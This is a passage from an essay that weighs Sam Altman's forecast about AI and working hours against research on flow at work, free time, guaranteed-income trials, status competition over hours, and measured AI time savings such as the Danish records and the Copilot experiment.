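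Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre suggested that people judge what they want "by social conventions rather than by the reality of their feelings". On this view, people say they look forward to the weekend because they are expected to, even while they are having some of the best moments of their week at work. This is very close to Altman's prediction. They also suggested that people manage free time badly, spending too much of it on television and not organising it around anything absorbing.

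Engeser and Baumann (2014) offer a less paradoxical explanation in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*. They point out that the 1989 study measured flow only indirectly, by counting people as in flow whenever they rated both the challenge of a task and the skill it required above their own average. Jobs are usually more challenging than evenings at home, so the study was likely to find flow at work. Asking people whether they would rather be doing something else also invites them to compare their current task with the nicest alternative they can think of.

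Engeser and Baumann therefore measured flow directly, with ten questions about absorption and control. They signalled 100 employees in Germany seven times a day for a week. They separated active leisure, such as sport, hobbies and seeing friends, from passive leisure, such as watching television and lying on the sofa. The scores below run from 1 to 7.

| Activity | Flow | Happiness | Stress and worry |
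|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5.28 | 4.92 | 3.01 |
| Active leisure | 5.20 | 5.45 | 2.45 |
| Passive leisure | 4.33 | 5.24 | 2.34 |
| Chores and other obligations | 4.71 | 4.97 | 2.91 |

Work produced the most flow, but active leisure was close behind. People were happier in both kinds of leisure than at work, and about as happy doing chores as doing their jobs. So when people at work wish they were somewhere else, they don't seem to be misreading their feelings, because even though work absorbs them, they are happier during leisure.

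Engeser and Baumann expected flow at work to make people happier in the leisure time that followed, but when they tested this, they found no sign of it. Their result counts against one possible defence of Altman's forecast, that being absorbed in work makes the evening more enjoyable. Gardening, painting and making music also scored higher for flow (5.72) than the central tasks of people's jobs (5.40). People can therefore find absorbing activities outside work, although many may need encouragement to start. The sample contained many office staff and researchers and few manual workers, so the results should, if anything, make work look better than it is for workers in general.

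### Idleness, free time and unemployment

Altman also thinks people need something to do. *Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness* (Hsee, Yang and Wang, 2010) tested this on a small scale in two experiments, which Chicago Booth Review's *Idle Trap* (2013) describes. Students filled in a survey, then had to wait 15 minutes for the next one. They could hand in the form just outside the room and wait, or walk to a more distant drop-off point and back, which took 12 to 15 minutes. Either way they got a piece of chocolate.

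When the near and far places offered the same chocolates, only 32 per cent of the students chose to walk to the far one. When one place had milk chocolate and the other dark, 59 per cent did, whichever kind was farther away. They seem to have wanted an excuse to be busy, and a trivial one was enough. The students who walked were happier than those who waited. In the second experiment the researchers told students where to go, and those sent on the long walk were happier too.

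The result supports Altman's view that people can be happier busy than idle, even when they wouldn't have chosen to be busy. It gives less support to the motive he described, because the walkers weren't useful to anybody and needed only a pretext to walk. When the researchers described the choice to other people, most predicted that walking would make them happier.

The experiment is weak evidence about the workweek, though, because the students had put their belongings aside and had nothing to do for 15 minutes. Someone with a free Friday doesn't need a job to give her a reason to go for a walk. The students would probably have preferred almost any ordinary leisure activity to waiting, and perhaps to the errand as well.

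The best evidence here on larger amounts of free time is *Having Too Little or Too Much Time* (Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield, 2021), which analysed a survey of 21,736 Americans. Respondents listed everything they had done in the past 24 hours and rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best). People with less than two hours of free time a day rated their lives lower than those with two to five hours. Above five hours, ratings fell.

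The fall was very small. Each hour of free time beyond about three and a half went with a drop of 0.04 of a step on the ladder, while being married went with a rise of more than half a step. Free time explained less than half of one per cent of the differences in people's ratings. The data also can't show that free time caused the drop, since illness, for instance, both lowers people's ratings of their lives and keeps them at home. Sharif and colleagues still found the pattern when they left out the unemployed or people past retirement age.

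A four-day week would free eight hours a week, or about 70 minutes a day. People in work already averaged 4.4 hours of free time a day in the survey, so they would have about five and a half. These figures roughly imply a loss of around 0.05 of a step. A four-hour week would free about five hours a day, raising the average to nine and a half, with a loss of about 0.2 of a step. By this measure, even the near-workless life that Altman ruled out would not be a disaster, at least for people whose income stayed the same.

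How people used their free time mattered more. Sharif and colleagues found no significant fall in well-being among people who spent it with others or on activities widely seen as productive, such as exercise and hobbies. The more time people spent socialising, the better they rated their lives. In a separate survey of 13,639 workers, who averaged under two hours of free time on working days, satisfaction rose up to about two hours and then levelled off without a significant fall. Very few of those workers had more than five hours, so the survey was unlikely to detect any harm from too much free time. The results do suggest that many workers would benefit from an extra hour, and workers in four-day-week trials have reported less burnout.

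Unemployment is harder on people than this suggests. Bryson and MacKerron cite research showing that losing a job causes a steep fall in well-being that lasts until people leave unemployment, whereas they adjust to most other changes in their lives. Lost pay must be part of the reason, but probably not all of it. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job also gives people a structure for their time and regular contact with others.

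Another study that Bryson and MacKerron cite found that unemployed people were sadder than employed people when doing the same things, but made up for it over the day by spending more time on things they enjoyed. They had good days even though they were dissatisfied with their lives. So work can make life better as a whole even though it makes the average hour slightly worse. This is the best-supported sense in which people might be said to enjoy working.

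People who lose their jobs lose their income, colleagues, routine and standing all at once, usually against their will. A woman who goes from five days to four keeps her job, her colleagues and a reason to get up four mornings a week, so the harm of unemployment is not an argument for a 40-hour week.

### What people do when they need wages less

Altman helped fund an experiment that tests how much people want to keep their working hours. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024) gave 1,000 randomly chosen low-income people in two American states $1,000 a month each for three years, with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month each.

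A cash payment is a cleaner test than a pay rise because it has an income effect but no substitution effect. It makes people richer without increasing the pay they lose by taking an hour off. If people want their last hours of work for their own sake, the money shouldn't change how long they work.

The cash payments reduced work only slightly. In the first version of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimated that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, or about 15 minutes less per working day. Their partners cut back by a similar amount. The share of recipients in the labour market, meaning those working or looking for work, fell by two percentage points. If those people would otherwise have worked 35 hours a week, they account for 0.7 hours of the average reduction, or perhaps half. The rest came from slightly shorter hours. Leisure increased more than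 any other use of time the researchers tracked.

In a revised version dated January 2026, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that recipients' other income fell by about $2,000 a year, or roughly a sixth of the $12,000 they received each year. The original estimate was $1,500. Recipients gave up some earnings and had the rest of the money to spend, and their spending rose in every category.

The results partly support both Altman and his critics. People who could afford a little more free time took it, and in the paper's conclusion, which the magazine Reason quoted, the researchers write that time away from work is "something they prize highly". But recipients spent far more of the money on things than on free time, much as Altman would expect, since he thinks people always want more. Their well-being rose in the first year and then fell back to the level of the comparison group, which seems consistent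 with his remark that expectations go up.

The experiment can't show whether people would work without needing the money, because $1,000 a month is not enough to live on and everyone knew the payments would end. Someone who gives up a good job for three years of cash may struggle to get it back, so a permanent income might reduce hours more. The average also combines age groups with different results. According to *Key Findings* from OpenResearch, which ran the experiment, recipients over 30 showed no significant change in employment or hours, while those under 30 were about four percentage points less likely to have a job. OpenResearch treats these comparisons as exploratory.

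Other American trials of this kind have not found that people stop working. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a 2026 working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomised pilots with published results on employment. On average, the share of recipients with jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points. Only four of the 30 pilots had at least 500 recipients, so the average rests mostly on small studies with imprecise results. It also measures how many people had jobs, not how long they worked, so it would miss anyone who kept a job but worked fewer hours.

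### How many days people say they want

In 2018 Schawbel, the workplace researcher who expects employers to keep the gains from AI, asked 3,000 employees in eight countries how many days a week they would work if their pay stayed the same. Four days was the most popular answer, chosen by 34 per cent. Another 28 per cent chose five, and only 4 per cent chose none.

Only 4 per cent of respondents chose full pay for doing nothing. Some of the others may have found the idea too far-fetched to take seriously, or felt that it would be wrong to take the money. Still, the answer strongly suggests that most people want some work in their lives. Altman is right about that, and so was Keynes when he proposed a three-hour workday.

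The 28 per cent who chose five days may support Altman's forecast more, because they didn't want a fifth day off even though it would have cost them nothing. But they are a minority, and at least 38 per cent wanted fewer than five days, counting only those who chose four or none. The true figure is probably much higher, since the remaining third must have chosen one, two, three, six or seven days.

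Agreeing to a shorter week at the same pay doesn't show how much someone wants it, because they give up no income. Altman argues that people will choose more income over more time, so a better question would ask how much pay they would give up for the extra day off. Many workers never get that choice, because employers offer jobs with fixed hours. The question also asked about days rather than hours, so respondents may have imagined working four longer days.

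In the same survey, 45 per cent said they could easily finish their work in five hours a day if nobody interrupted them. People may overrate their own efficiency, and some of the interruptions are presumably colleagues needing help. But if their estimate is even half right, many of the hours at the end of the day aren't useful. Schawbel thinks people fill them by managing appearances. The wish to be useful is a poor explanation for hours that workers themselves consider unnecessary.

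### Is Altman generalising from unusually good jobs?

TechSpot complained that Altman seemed to be thinking of satisfying, creative careers. That is a natural suspicion about someone who runs one of the world's best-known companies. If it is right, people in better jobs should feel better at work, relative to the rest of their lives, than people in worse jobs do.

Some evidence suggests that people do enjoy working. Shortform's *The Paradox Jobs Pose to Flow*, a summary of Csikszentmihalyi's research on flow, reports that managers were apathetic 11 per cent of the time at work and 61 per cent of the time during leisure. For blue-collar workers, the figures were 23 per cent and 46 per cent. Managers who feel less engaged at home might well assume that everyone else is happier at work too.

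Larger studies show weaker differences. Biskup and colleagues compared samples of workers in simple and complex jobs and found no difference in how work felt relative to the rest of life. However, they could use only 12 to 14 of their samples for this comparison, and averages for whole samples are an imprecise way to compare jobs. Better-educated people seemed to have more pleasant feelings at work, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

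Household income made little difference either. Among the app users in Bryson and MacKerron's study, work lowered happiness by about as much in households on £100,000 a year as in those on £30,000. The drop was about three points smaller in the poorest households, which had less than £12,000 a year. Bryson and MacKerron suggest that each pound matters more to poor people, or that they enjoy their free time less, perhaps because they have less money to spend on it. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that their jobs are nicer.

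Working conditions seem to affect enjoyment more than a job's status does. In Kahneman's study, women who felt under time pressure at work rated their enjoyment there at 2.88 out of 6, compared with 3.96 for women who didn't. That difference is about as large as the one between commuting and shopping with one's partner. Whether the job required specialised training mattered much less.

So TechSpot's objection is weaker than it sounds if it means that only people with glamorous jobs like working, but stronger if it is about control over one's work. Altman can choose much of what he works on, and presumably how fast, but most employees can't. A tool that let their employer raise the pace could make work less enjoyable even if it took over the dullest tasks.

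Among the British app users, working lowered happiness by two and a half points more for people who were married or in a relationship than for single people. This difference was larger than any between the middle and upper income groups. Bryson and MacKerron guess that people with partners have more to enjoy outside work.

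## Do people work long hours because they compete with one another?

Altman called life "like a relative game". People certainly compare themselves with others, but it is less obvious that this keeps them at work for 40 hours a week. If it does, that would support his forecast that people will stay busy and weaken his claim that they will secretly be happy.

### Things that growth can't multiply

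In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that people spend money largely to show their standing, and that they copy the rich. He thought they did this by spending rather than by being idle because people in modern societies live among strangers, who can see an expensive coat but not how much free time its owner has. *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours* (Bowles and Park, 2005) quotes this explanation at some length.

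The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for something whose value to its owner depends on having more or better than other people. A warm coat keeps its owner warm whatever the neighbours wear, but only a few houses can have the best view in town. Hirsch compared the pursuit of positional goods to a crowd watching a parade. One person who stands on tiptoe sees better, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better and they are all less comfortable.

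This supports part of what Altman said. Even if AI made coats almost free, it couldn't give everybody the best view, and people might keep working to outbid each other for it. Keynes made a similar point about the wish to feel superior.

The economist Robert Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that many of the costs people impose on others by competing this way are large and tangible, and go beyond envy. He compares these costs to pollution and proposes a tax modelled on the charges that factories pay for their waste.

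*Labor, Leisure, and Law* (Kovvali and Masur, 2025) gives the example of a city with a limited number of desirable apartments. Some workers put in extra hours to bid more for them, so the others have to do the same. If everyone works eight more hours a week at $25 an hour, each has another $200 to bid, and rents rise until much of that money goes to landlords. The same people end up in the same apartments, with eight fewer hours of free time a week.

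### Two colleagues and one promotion

Suppose Ana and Ben do the same job, and one of them will become the manager. Each can work 32 or 40 hours a week. Their employer will promote whoever works longer and toss a coin if they tie. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the outcome's value to Ana and the second is its value to Ben, counting pay, free time and the chance of promotion.

| | Ben works 32 hours | Ben works 40 hours |
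|---|---|---|
| Ana works 32 hours | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Ana works 40 hours | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Ben works 32 hours, Ana gets a payoff of 6 by working 32 and 7 by working 40. If Ben works 40, she gets 3 by working 32 and 5 by working 40. She does better working 40 hours whatever he does, and the same is true for Ben. So they both work 40 and get 5 each, although they would have gotten 6 each if both had worked 32. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

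Now suppose that Ana and Ben like being busy, so that both working 40 hours is worth 7 points to each of them. They still choose 40, but their interests no longer conflict, and neither could do any better. A rule that held them to 32 hours would leave each of them one point worse off.

Ana's and Ben's timesheets would show the same 40 hours in both cases. Asking Ana whether she wants to cut her own hours wouldn't distinguish the cases either. In the first case, she would say no because Ben would then get the promotion, but she would agree to a cut that applied to both of them.

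This can happen even if Ana enjoys her job. She and Ben are stuck whenever both working 40 hours is worth more than 3 but less than 6. She might rate her week at 5.9 and still be slightly better off if they both worked less. Altman's argument requires people to be happier with long hours than they would be if everyone cut back together, which is a much stronger claim than saying they don't mind their jobs.

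Two colleagues might agree over lunch to go home early, but Kovvali and Masur point out that such an agreement is much harder for a large workforce, especially if the employer rewards people who break it. In their example, a firm promises a bonus to whichever of two employees works longer and deducts it from the other's pay. Both work more, neither collects the bonus, and the firm pays nothing for the extra hours.

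*How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) shows that adding contestants or removing prizes makes a contest more wasteful, meaning roughly that people spend more effort on looking better than one another. In its simplest case, N people compete for one prize, which goes to whoever appears to be the best. A person who is better than a fraction F of the field wins with probability F^(N−1). Someone better than 90 per cent of people would beat one rival 90 per cent of the time, but would beat nine rivals at once only 39 per cent of the time. If AI left firms with fewer senior posts and just as many people who wanted them, it could therefore lengthen the workweek even though it saves work, at least where firms judge people by their hours.

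### What the example leaves out

The table counts only Ana and Ben. They may spend their 16 extra hours a week treating patients, who would benefit. Altman thinks that wanting more drives the economy, and rivalry does get people to do useful things for each other. That is a good reason not to count all 16 hours as lost. But it justifies long hours by their benefit to other people, so it doesn't justify unproductive ones, such as those spent staying late to be seen at a desk.

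A common limit on hours also restricts people who really want to work more. Suppose Ana rates the two of them working 40 hours at 5, and Ben rates it at 7. Without a limit, both work 40. If they each rate a 32-hour limit at 6, the limit gains Ana a point and loses Ben one. Whether the limit is a good idea depends on how many people are like Ana and how much they gain. Kovvali and Masur argue that a meaningful number of Americans work more than they would like, because many occupations offer full-time work or nothing, but they don't claim that the typical American works too much.

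### Do people compare pay more than time off?

Competition between people lengthens the workweek only if they compare incomes more than they compare free time. If they compared both equally, they would have as much reason to compete for free time as for income.

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested this in *Is More Always Better?* (1998), a survey of 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. One question offered a choice between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the smaller income. A similar question offered two weeks of holiday while others got one, or four weeks while others got eight, and far fewer people chose the shorter holiday.

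Later surveys mostly had similar results. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes one by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, who questioned a random sample of Swedes and found that the value people place on income and cars depends heavily on what others have, in contrast to leisure and car safety. It also quotes a survey by Alpizar and colleagues, who found that comparison mattered less for holidays than for houses and cars but was still "considerable".

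*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* disputes this evidence, arguing that the answers depend on how the survey is set up and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. The objection has some force, because nobody gets to choose between two societies, and a respondent who gives up half their salary on a questionnaire loses no money. Even taken at face value, these surveys support only the rivalry explanation's premise that people care about relative income. They don't show that anyone works longer because of it.

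### Inequality and hours

Bowles and Park looked at working hours directly. In their model, people compare their own spending with that of a richer group. Suppose a woman who earns $20 an hour would work 32 hours a week if she ignored everyone else, and rich people work the same hours at $60 an hour and spend $1,920 a week. If a tenth of their spending counts against hers, her first $192 each week only keeps her from feeling poor. Earning that takes 9.6 hours, so she works 41.6 hours in all. If the rich start earning $80 an hour, she works 44.8 hours, even though she still earns $20 an hour.

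If everyone's pay doubles, however, her hours stay the same, because she earns twice as much but has twice as much to keep up with. On this model, AI wouldn't shorten the workweek if it raised all incomes equally, and would lengthen it if the rich gained most. The model, which doesn't assume that anyone is happy to compete, is probably the most precise version of Altman's "relative game".

To test the idea, Bowles and Park collected data on annual working hours in ten rich countries between 1963 and 1998. Their main measure of inequality was the ratio of earnings near the top (the 90th percentile) to earnings in the middle. When inequality was one standard deviation higher, people worked 3.4 per cent more hours, or about 60 extra hours a year for someone who works 1,800. With two other measures of inequality, the increases were 2.2 and 1.8 per cent. Taken literally, the main estimate means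 that inequality accounted for 59 per cent of the difference in hours between the United States and Sweden in 1992.

Those estimates adjust for lasting differences between countries, such as culture, and for changes in wages, unemployment and the share of women who work. Without the adjustment for lasting differences, the main estimate is three times as large, so simply comparing the United States with Sweden, which is more equal, would greatly exaggerate the effect.

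It's harder to tell whether inequality leads to long hours or the reverse. Long hours among high earners could widen the gap in pay, and Bowles and Park could not find an outside event that changed inequality alone. They got nearly the same result using the previous year's inequality, but this is a weak check because inequality changes so slowly. Park's separate study of American couples provides a better one. It found that wives were more likely to have or seek a job where incomes among men were more unequal, and the wives' decisions are unlikely to have caused that inequality.

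Linda Bell and Richard Freeman offered a different explanation in 2001. In an unequal workplace a promotion brings a bigger raise, so people work more hours to get one. Ana would be working for the bigger raise, without caring how the rich live. Bowles and Park answer that longer hours also go with pay gaps between industries, which a worker can't close by impressing her own boss. They concede that the two explanations may be impossible to separate and that both are probably true. Either would fit Altman's remark, since both involve competition.

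Competition can't fully explain working hours, because people were already competing during the long fall in hours after 1870. Bowles and Park suggest that rising incomes and a long decline in the richest people's share of income both helped shorten hours in many countries.

They also cite surveys in which most workers preferred their current hours and pay to working less for less money. Altman could take this as support, but the answers have the same problem as Ana's, because each person is thinking about cutting her own hours while everyone else's stay the same. In a later model by Oh, Park and Bowles, employees want longer hours because they emulate the rich. But employers in the model may set hours longer still, and employees may then turn to unions or governments to shorten them.

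Bowles and Park describe a limit on the hours of the rich that could leave everyone better off. A rich person who chooses her own hours gains almost nothing from the last hour she works, so she would lose very little from a small cut, while everyone who was trying to keep up with her would benefit. They could then compensate her and still be better off, as long as she spent the compensation on things that nobody else could see.

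### The contest inside law firms

The closest real case to Ana and Ben is the large law firm, where junior lawyers, called associates, compete to become partners. *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) starts from the fact that partners share their income. If one of ten equal partners brings in $100,000 less, she loses only $10,000 and her colleagues lose the rest. So partners want to promote people who will work very hard even when they have little financial reason to.

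Partners can't directly observe whether an associate likes long hours, so they look at billable hours, the time an associate charges to clients. Associates who would prefer a shorter week then have a reason to bill more, to pass for people who like long hours. Those who do like long hours have to bill even more to stand out. Landers and colleagues conclude that firms require inefficiently long hours, and support this with data from two large firms.

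This is better evidence of a mechanism than a correlation between countries, because it identifies who is competing, for what, and how they measure who is ahead. But the study covers two firms in a profession with an unusually explicit contest for promotion, so we can't assume that a nurse or a bus driver works 40 hours for the same reason. It also can't show how many of the hours the contest caused, because nobody changed the promotion rules at random to see whether hours fell.

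In an online poll by the ABA Journal, 84.2 per cent of 2,377 respondents were willing to earn less in exchange for lower billable-hour requirements, according to Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007). A firm's requirement usually covers all its associates, so this is close to asking Ana and Ben whether they would cut their hours together. However, the poll was unscientific, and unhappy lawyers had more reason to answer it.

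Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* describes a survey of more than 1,700 partners, most of whom seemed to find their hours worth it, while junior lawyers disagreed sharply. Partners who billed more hours were not paid more for that reason alone, so money doesn't easily explain their contentment. But partners are the lawyers who won the competition for promotion, and many who hated the hours had presumably left before they could be promoted. Company founders who say that people like being busy may be unrepresentative for the same reason.

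### Busyness as a status symbol

Being busy may now bring prestige of its own, at least among Americans, though Veblen assumed it didn't. In one of a series of experiments for *Conspicuous Consumption of Time* (2017), Silvia Bellezza, Neeru Paharia and Anat Keinan had participants read about a 35-year-old man called Jeff. Some read that he worked long hours and had a full calendar, others that he didn't work and had a leisurely life. Americans thought the busy Jeff had higher status, while Italians thought the leisurely one did. Bellezza and colleagues explain the American result by arguing that people assume a busy person is competent and ambitious, and therefore in demand.

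Participants read randomly assigned descriptions of Jeff, so the experiment shows that busyness changed how they judged him, but not that people work longer to impress others. The leisurely Jeff had no job, so the result may not apply to someone who works a 32-hour week. The Italian answers suggest that whether busyness is impressive may depend on a country's customs, which could change. Bellezza (2024), in *How Busyness Became the New Status Symbol*, notes that long hours did not historically win admiration and asks whether a "leisure renaissance" is coming.

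If busyness confers status, Ana is under more pressure to work. In Veblen's account she loses only money by taking time off, but if colleagues admire a full calendar, a free Friday could also lower her standing, even when she can afford it. People would also have a reason to complain loudly about how busy they are. Altman expects people who complain to be happier than they sound, and some of their complaints may be boasts.

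### Firms that race each other

Employers can face the same dilemma as their staff. Kovvali and Masur argue that if one service firm protects its workers' evenings, a competitor can take its business by promising clients that someone will always be available. In that situation, a sympathetic boss isn't enough and an agreement within one firm wouldn't last long, so a limit on hours would have to cover competitors too.

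The companies building AI are in an intense race of this kind, and some of their staff work extremely long weeks. 凤凰网's *科技领袖宣称AI将带来四天工作制，然而员工每周还要工作90小时* (2026) relays a BBC interview with a technical employee who left OpenAI in 2025. The employee worked at least 70 hours a week, often went to the office at weekends, and never saw OpenAI try the four-day week that it has since urged on other employers. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that some big development pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic last for weeks and require more than 90 hours of work a week.

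These accounts come from only a few employees, and the 90-hour weeks are peaks, so they don't show what is typical. The former OpenAI employee later worked about 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, outside the busiest periods. That is still long, but it is at least ten hours less than the 70 at OpenAI, which suggests that an endless appetite for work didn't account for all of the earlier hours.

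Other companies advertise their long hours. Rilla, an AI start-up in New York, spends $1.7 million a year on housing stipends so that staff will live near the office and work 72-hour weeks, according to *Rilla pays $1.7M a year in rent for 72-hour-week staff* (Stan, 2026). That matches the "996" schedule associated with Chinese technology firms, from 9am to 9pm, six days a week. Rilla's chief executive says the stipends are about flow. *The Silicon Valley job that demands three years of 24/7 hustle* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that bosses in technology and other industries have become much more candid with job seekers about the hours they want. Such candour presumably drives away people who want evenings off, so the staff who remain may well like the hours, in which case they would tell us little about everyone else.

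DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that investors valued at about $60 billion in June 2026, is an exception. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't do overtime* (Royle, 2026) contrasts it with the Silicon Valley firms that are adopting 996. Liang says his workers have no overtime and no KPIs (numerical performance targets), and he told them that "research needs a relaxed environment" (*DeepSeek's founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime*, 2026). Employees have assigned tasks for only half of their working day and decide for themselves how to use the rest.

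This is a founder's description of his own company, and he gave no figures for hours. Unstructured time at work also isn't time off. But if his description is accurate, even intense competition between AI companies doesn't force every one of them to demand very long weeks. Ana works 40 hours because whoever works longer gets the promotion, but a research company gains much less by outworking its rivals if its tired staff have worse ideas.

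## What has AI done to working hours so far?

AI has saved workers some time, but there is little sign yet that it has shortened their week. The newest American estimate of the time saved is about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, while a four-day week would require saving eight hours. In Denmark, recorded hours did not change for people who took up AI chatbots. Some researchers have found people working longer because of AI. Others suspect that employers are hiring fewer people, which would reduce the total amount of work without giving anyone a shorter week.

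### What can happen to a saved hour

If a chatbot cuts the time an accountant spends on a weekly client report from three hours to two, the hour counts as time saved no matter how she uses it.

| What happens to the hour | Her week | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| She starts another report | 40 hours | The firm produces more |
| She improves the first report | 40 hours | The client gets better work |
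| She checks the chatbot's figures | 40 hours | Part of the saving disappears |
| She takes longer breaks | 40 hours | Her job gets easier |
| She goes home early | 39 hours | She gains free time |
| Her firm hires fewer accountants | 40 hours | Somebody else doesn't get a job |

Her week gets shorter only if she goes home early, which she would find hard to arrange alone. Her contract is for 40 hours, and finishing one report quickly gives her employer no reason to change that. The time saved also tends to be spread thinly, since fifty minutes a week is only ten minutes a day. To take Friday off, she would have to combine the time saved across the whole week, and her clients and colleagues would have to manage without her that day.

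The time a worker saves with AI may not be worth much to her employer. Futurism quoted the economist Anders Humlum, who gave the example of saving time on an email and then asked, "Is the marginal task I'm shifting my work toward a productive task?" If she works faster but spends the ten minutes she saved on a less important email, she achieves very little with the extra time.

The case in the last row of the table is easy to miss in statistics. If 40 accountants each save an hour a week, the office saves 40 hours, equivalent to one full-time job. It could send everyone home an hour early, and the average week would fall to 39 hours. Or it could leave a post empty when someone resigns. The remaining 39 people would still work 40 hours each, so the average week wouldn't change, even though the office would have cut the same 40 hours of labour.

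### How much time AI saves

Bick, Blandin and Deming publish the best regular estimates of time saved by generative AI in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a quarterly series based on a nationally representative online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They ask people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They count workers who didn't use AI as saving no time.

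| Quarter | Share of all work hours saved | In a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.4% | 34 minutes |
| Spring 2025 | 1.8% | 43 minutes |
| Late 2025 | 2.0% | 48 minutes |
| Spring 2026 | 2.2% | 52 minutes |
| Needed for a four-day week | 20% | 8 hours |

The saving has grown by about half a percentage point a year. At that pace, it would reach eight hours in about 35 years. But it has also grown by about a third each year, and if that rate continued, it would reach eight hours in about eight years. Seven quarters of data are too few to tell which projection is better, and the saving hardly changed between the first and second quarters of 2026.

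The average includes many people who don't use AI at work. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports from the same survey that 39.2 per cent of workers had used AI at work in the past week. If they work about as many hours as everyone else, they saved an average of a little over two hours each that week. Workers used AI during 6.3 per cent of all work hours, so each hour of use saved roughly 20 minutes. At that rate, someone would have to use AI for about 23 hours a week to save the eight hours needed for a four-day week.

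Bick and colleagues estimate that AI saved only 3.2 per cent of working hours in early 2026 even in business and financial jobs, where much of the work is reading, writing and calculating. That is about 77 minutes a week, double the saving a year earlier.

These figures depend on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, which may be wrong. The highest answer available is "more than 4" hours, so someone who saved five hours gives the same answer as someone who saved 15. The survey may therefore understate the savings of the heaviest users, who would be the first to save enough time for a four-day week.

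Companies that sell software report much larger savings. Schawbel writes that his firm's research with the software company GoTo found that employees saved more than two hours a day. OpenAI's 2025 report on its business customers covered 9,000 employees at about 100 organisations. Many said they saved 40 to 60 minutes a day, and heavy users saved more than ten hours a week, according to Asianet Newsable.

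This is weak evidence. OpenAI's customers had already decided its products were worth paying for, so firms that tried AI and gave up are unlikely to appear in its figures. A vendor can also choose which questions to ask and which answers to publish. The GoTo figure is hard to believe as an average for all office workers. Saving ten hours a week is more than a four-day week requires, so if that were typical, many offices could already close on Fridays without losing output.

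### Danish records of hours

The strongest evidence on hours themselves comes from Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that seemed especially open to chatbots, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of each person's monthly pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

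They compared how hours changed for chatbot users and for non-users in the same occupations. Comparing changes matters because the groups already differed. Users earned 4 to 9 per cent more than similar non-users, and that gap existed before ChatGPT.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on hours, and their estimates ruled out an average change of more than 2 per cent (48 minutes in a 40-hour week) in either direction. A forum post titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects?* quotes the abstract of an earlier version, which put average time savings at 2.8 per cent. If users had taken all of that saving as time off, the records should just about have shown it, although a smaller reduction could have gone unnoticed.

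At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff to use them, 19 per cent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in pay or hours, even among people who used chatbots daily or reported substantial gains.

They also asked users what they did with the time. Eighty-five per cent moved on to other tasks, about 30 per cent spent more time on the same ones, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. People could evidently give more than one answer.

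Chatbots had also created work. More than a third of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved reviewing AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Many teachers now had to detect homework written by AI. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten still reported extra work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring and responding to how students used them.

The Danish records probably don't show when a salaried worker leaves at three on Fridays or answers emails at night. They end in 2024, and AI tools have improved a great deal since. If chatbots changed the hours of everyone in an occupation, comparing users with non-users wouldn't reveal it, so Humlum and Vestergaard also checked the 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark. It stayed steady at about 20 per cent.

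Survey respondents used their saved time to do more, as Altman would expect, but they reported what they did with the time, not what they would have chosen to do. According to Futurism, Humlum told Fortune that workers "are not exactly knocking on the boss's door asking for more work".

### The Copilot experiment

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave about half of 7,137 workers, randomly chosen, Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into its email, document and meeting software. Differences between the two groups should therefore be due to Copilot. The researchers measured what people did from the software's logs instead of asking them.

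Before the experiment, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the cut was 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent.

Some of that time seems to have become time off. Empirical Economics of AI, a site that summarises research, gives revised results for a broader group of users, who each week spent two hours less on email and about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less working outside normal hours. If the rest of their schedule didn't change, a bit less than a fifth of the time saved on email became free time in the evenings or at weekends.

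Much of the rest probably stayed in the working day. Regular users gained four hours a week of longer, uninterrupted stretches for other work, but showed no clear sign of writing more documents or taking on new responsibilities.

They also spent as much time in meetings as before, although they used Copilot most in meetings. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests two reasons. Copilot makes meetings more effective by transcribing and summarising them, but people were as likely to respond by moving more work, such as brainstorming, into meetings as by clearing their schedules. Meetings are also harder to shorten alone than email is to answer faster, because they require colleagues' agreement, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot.

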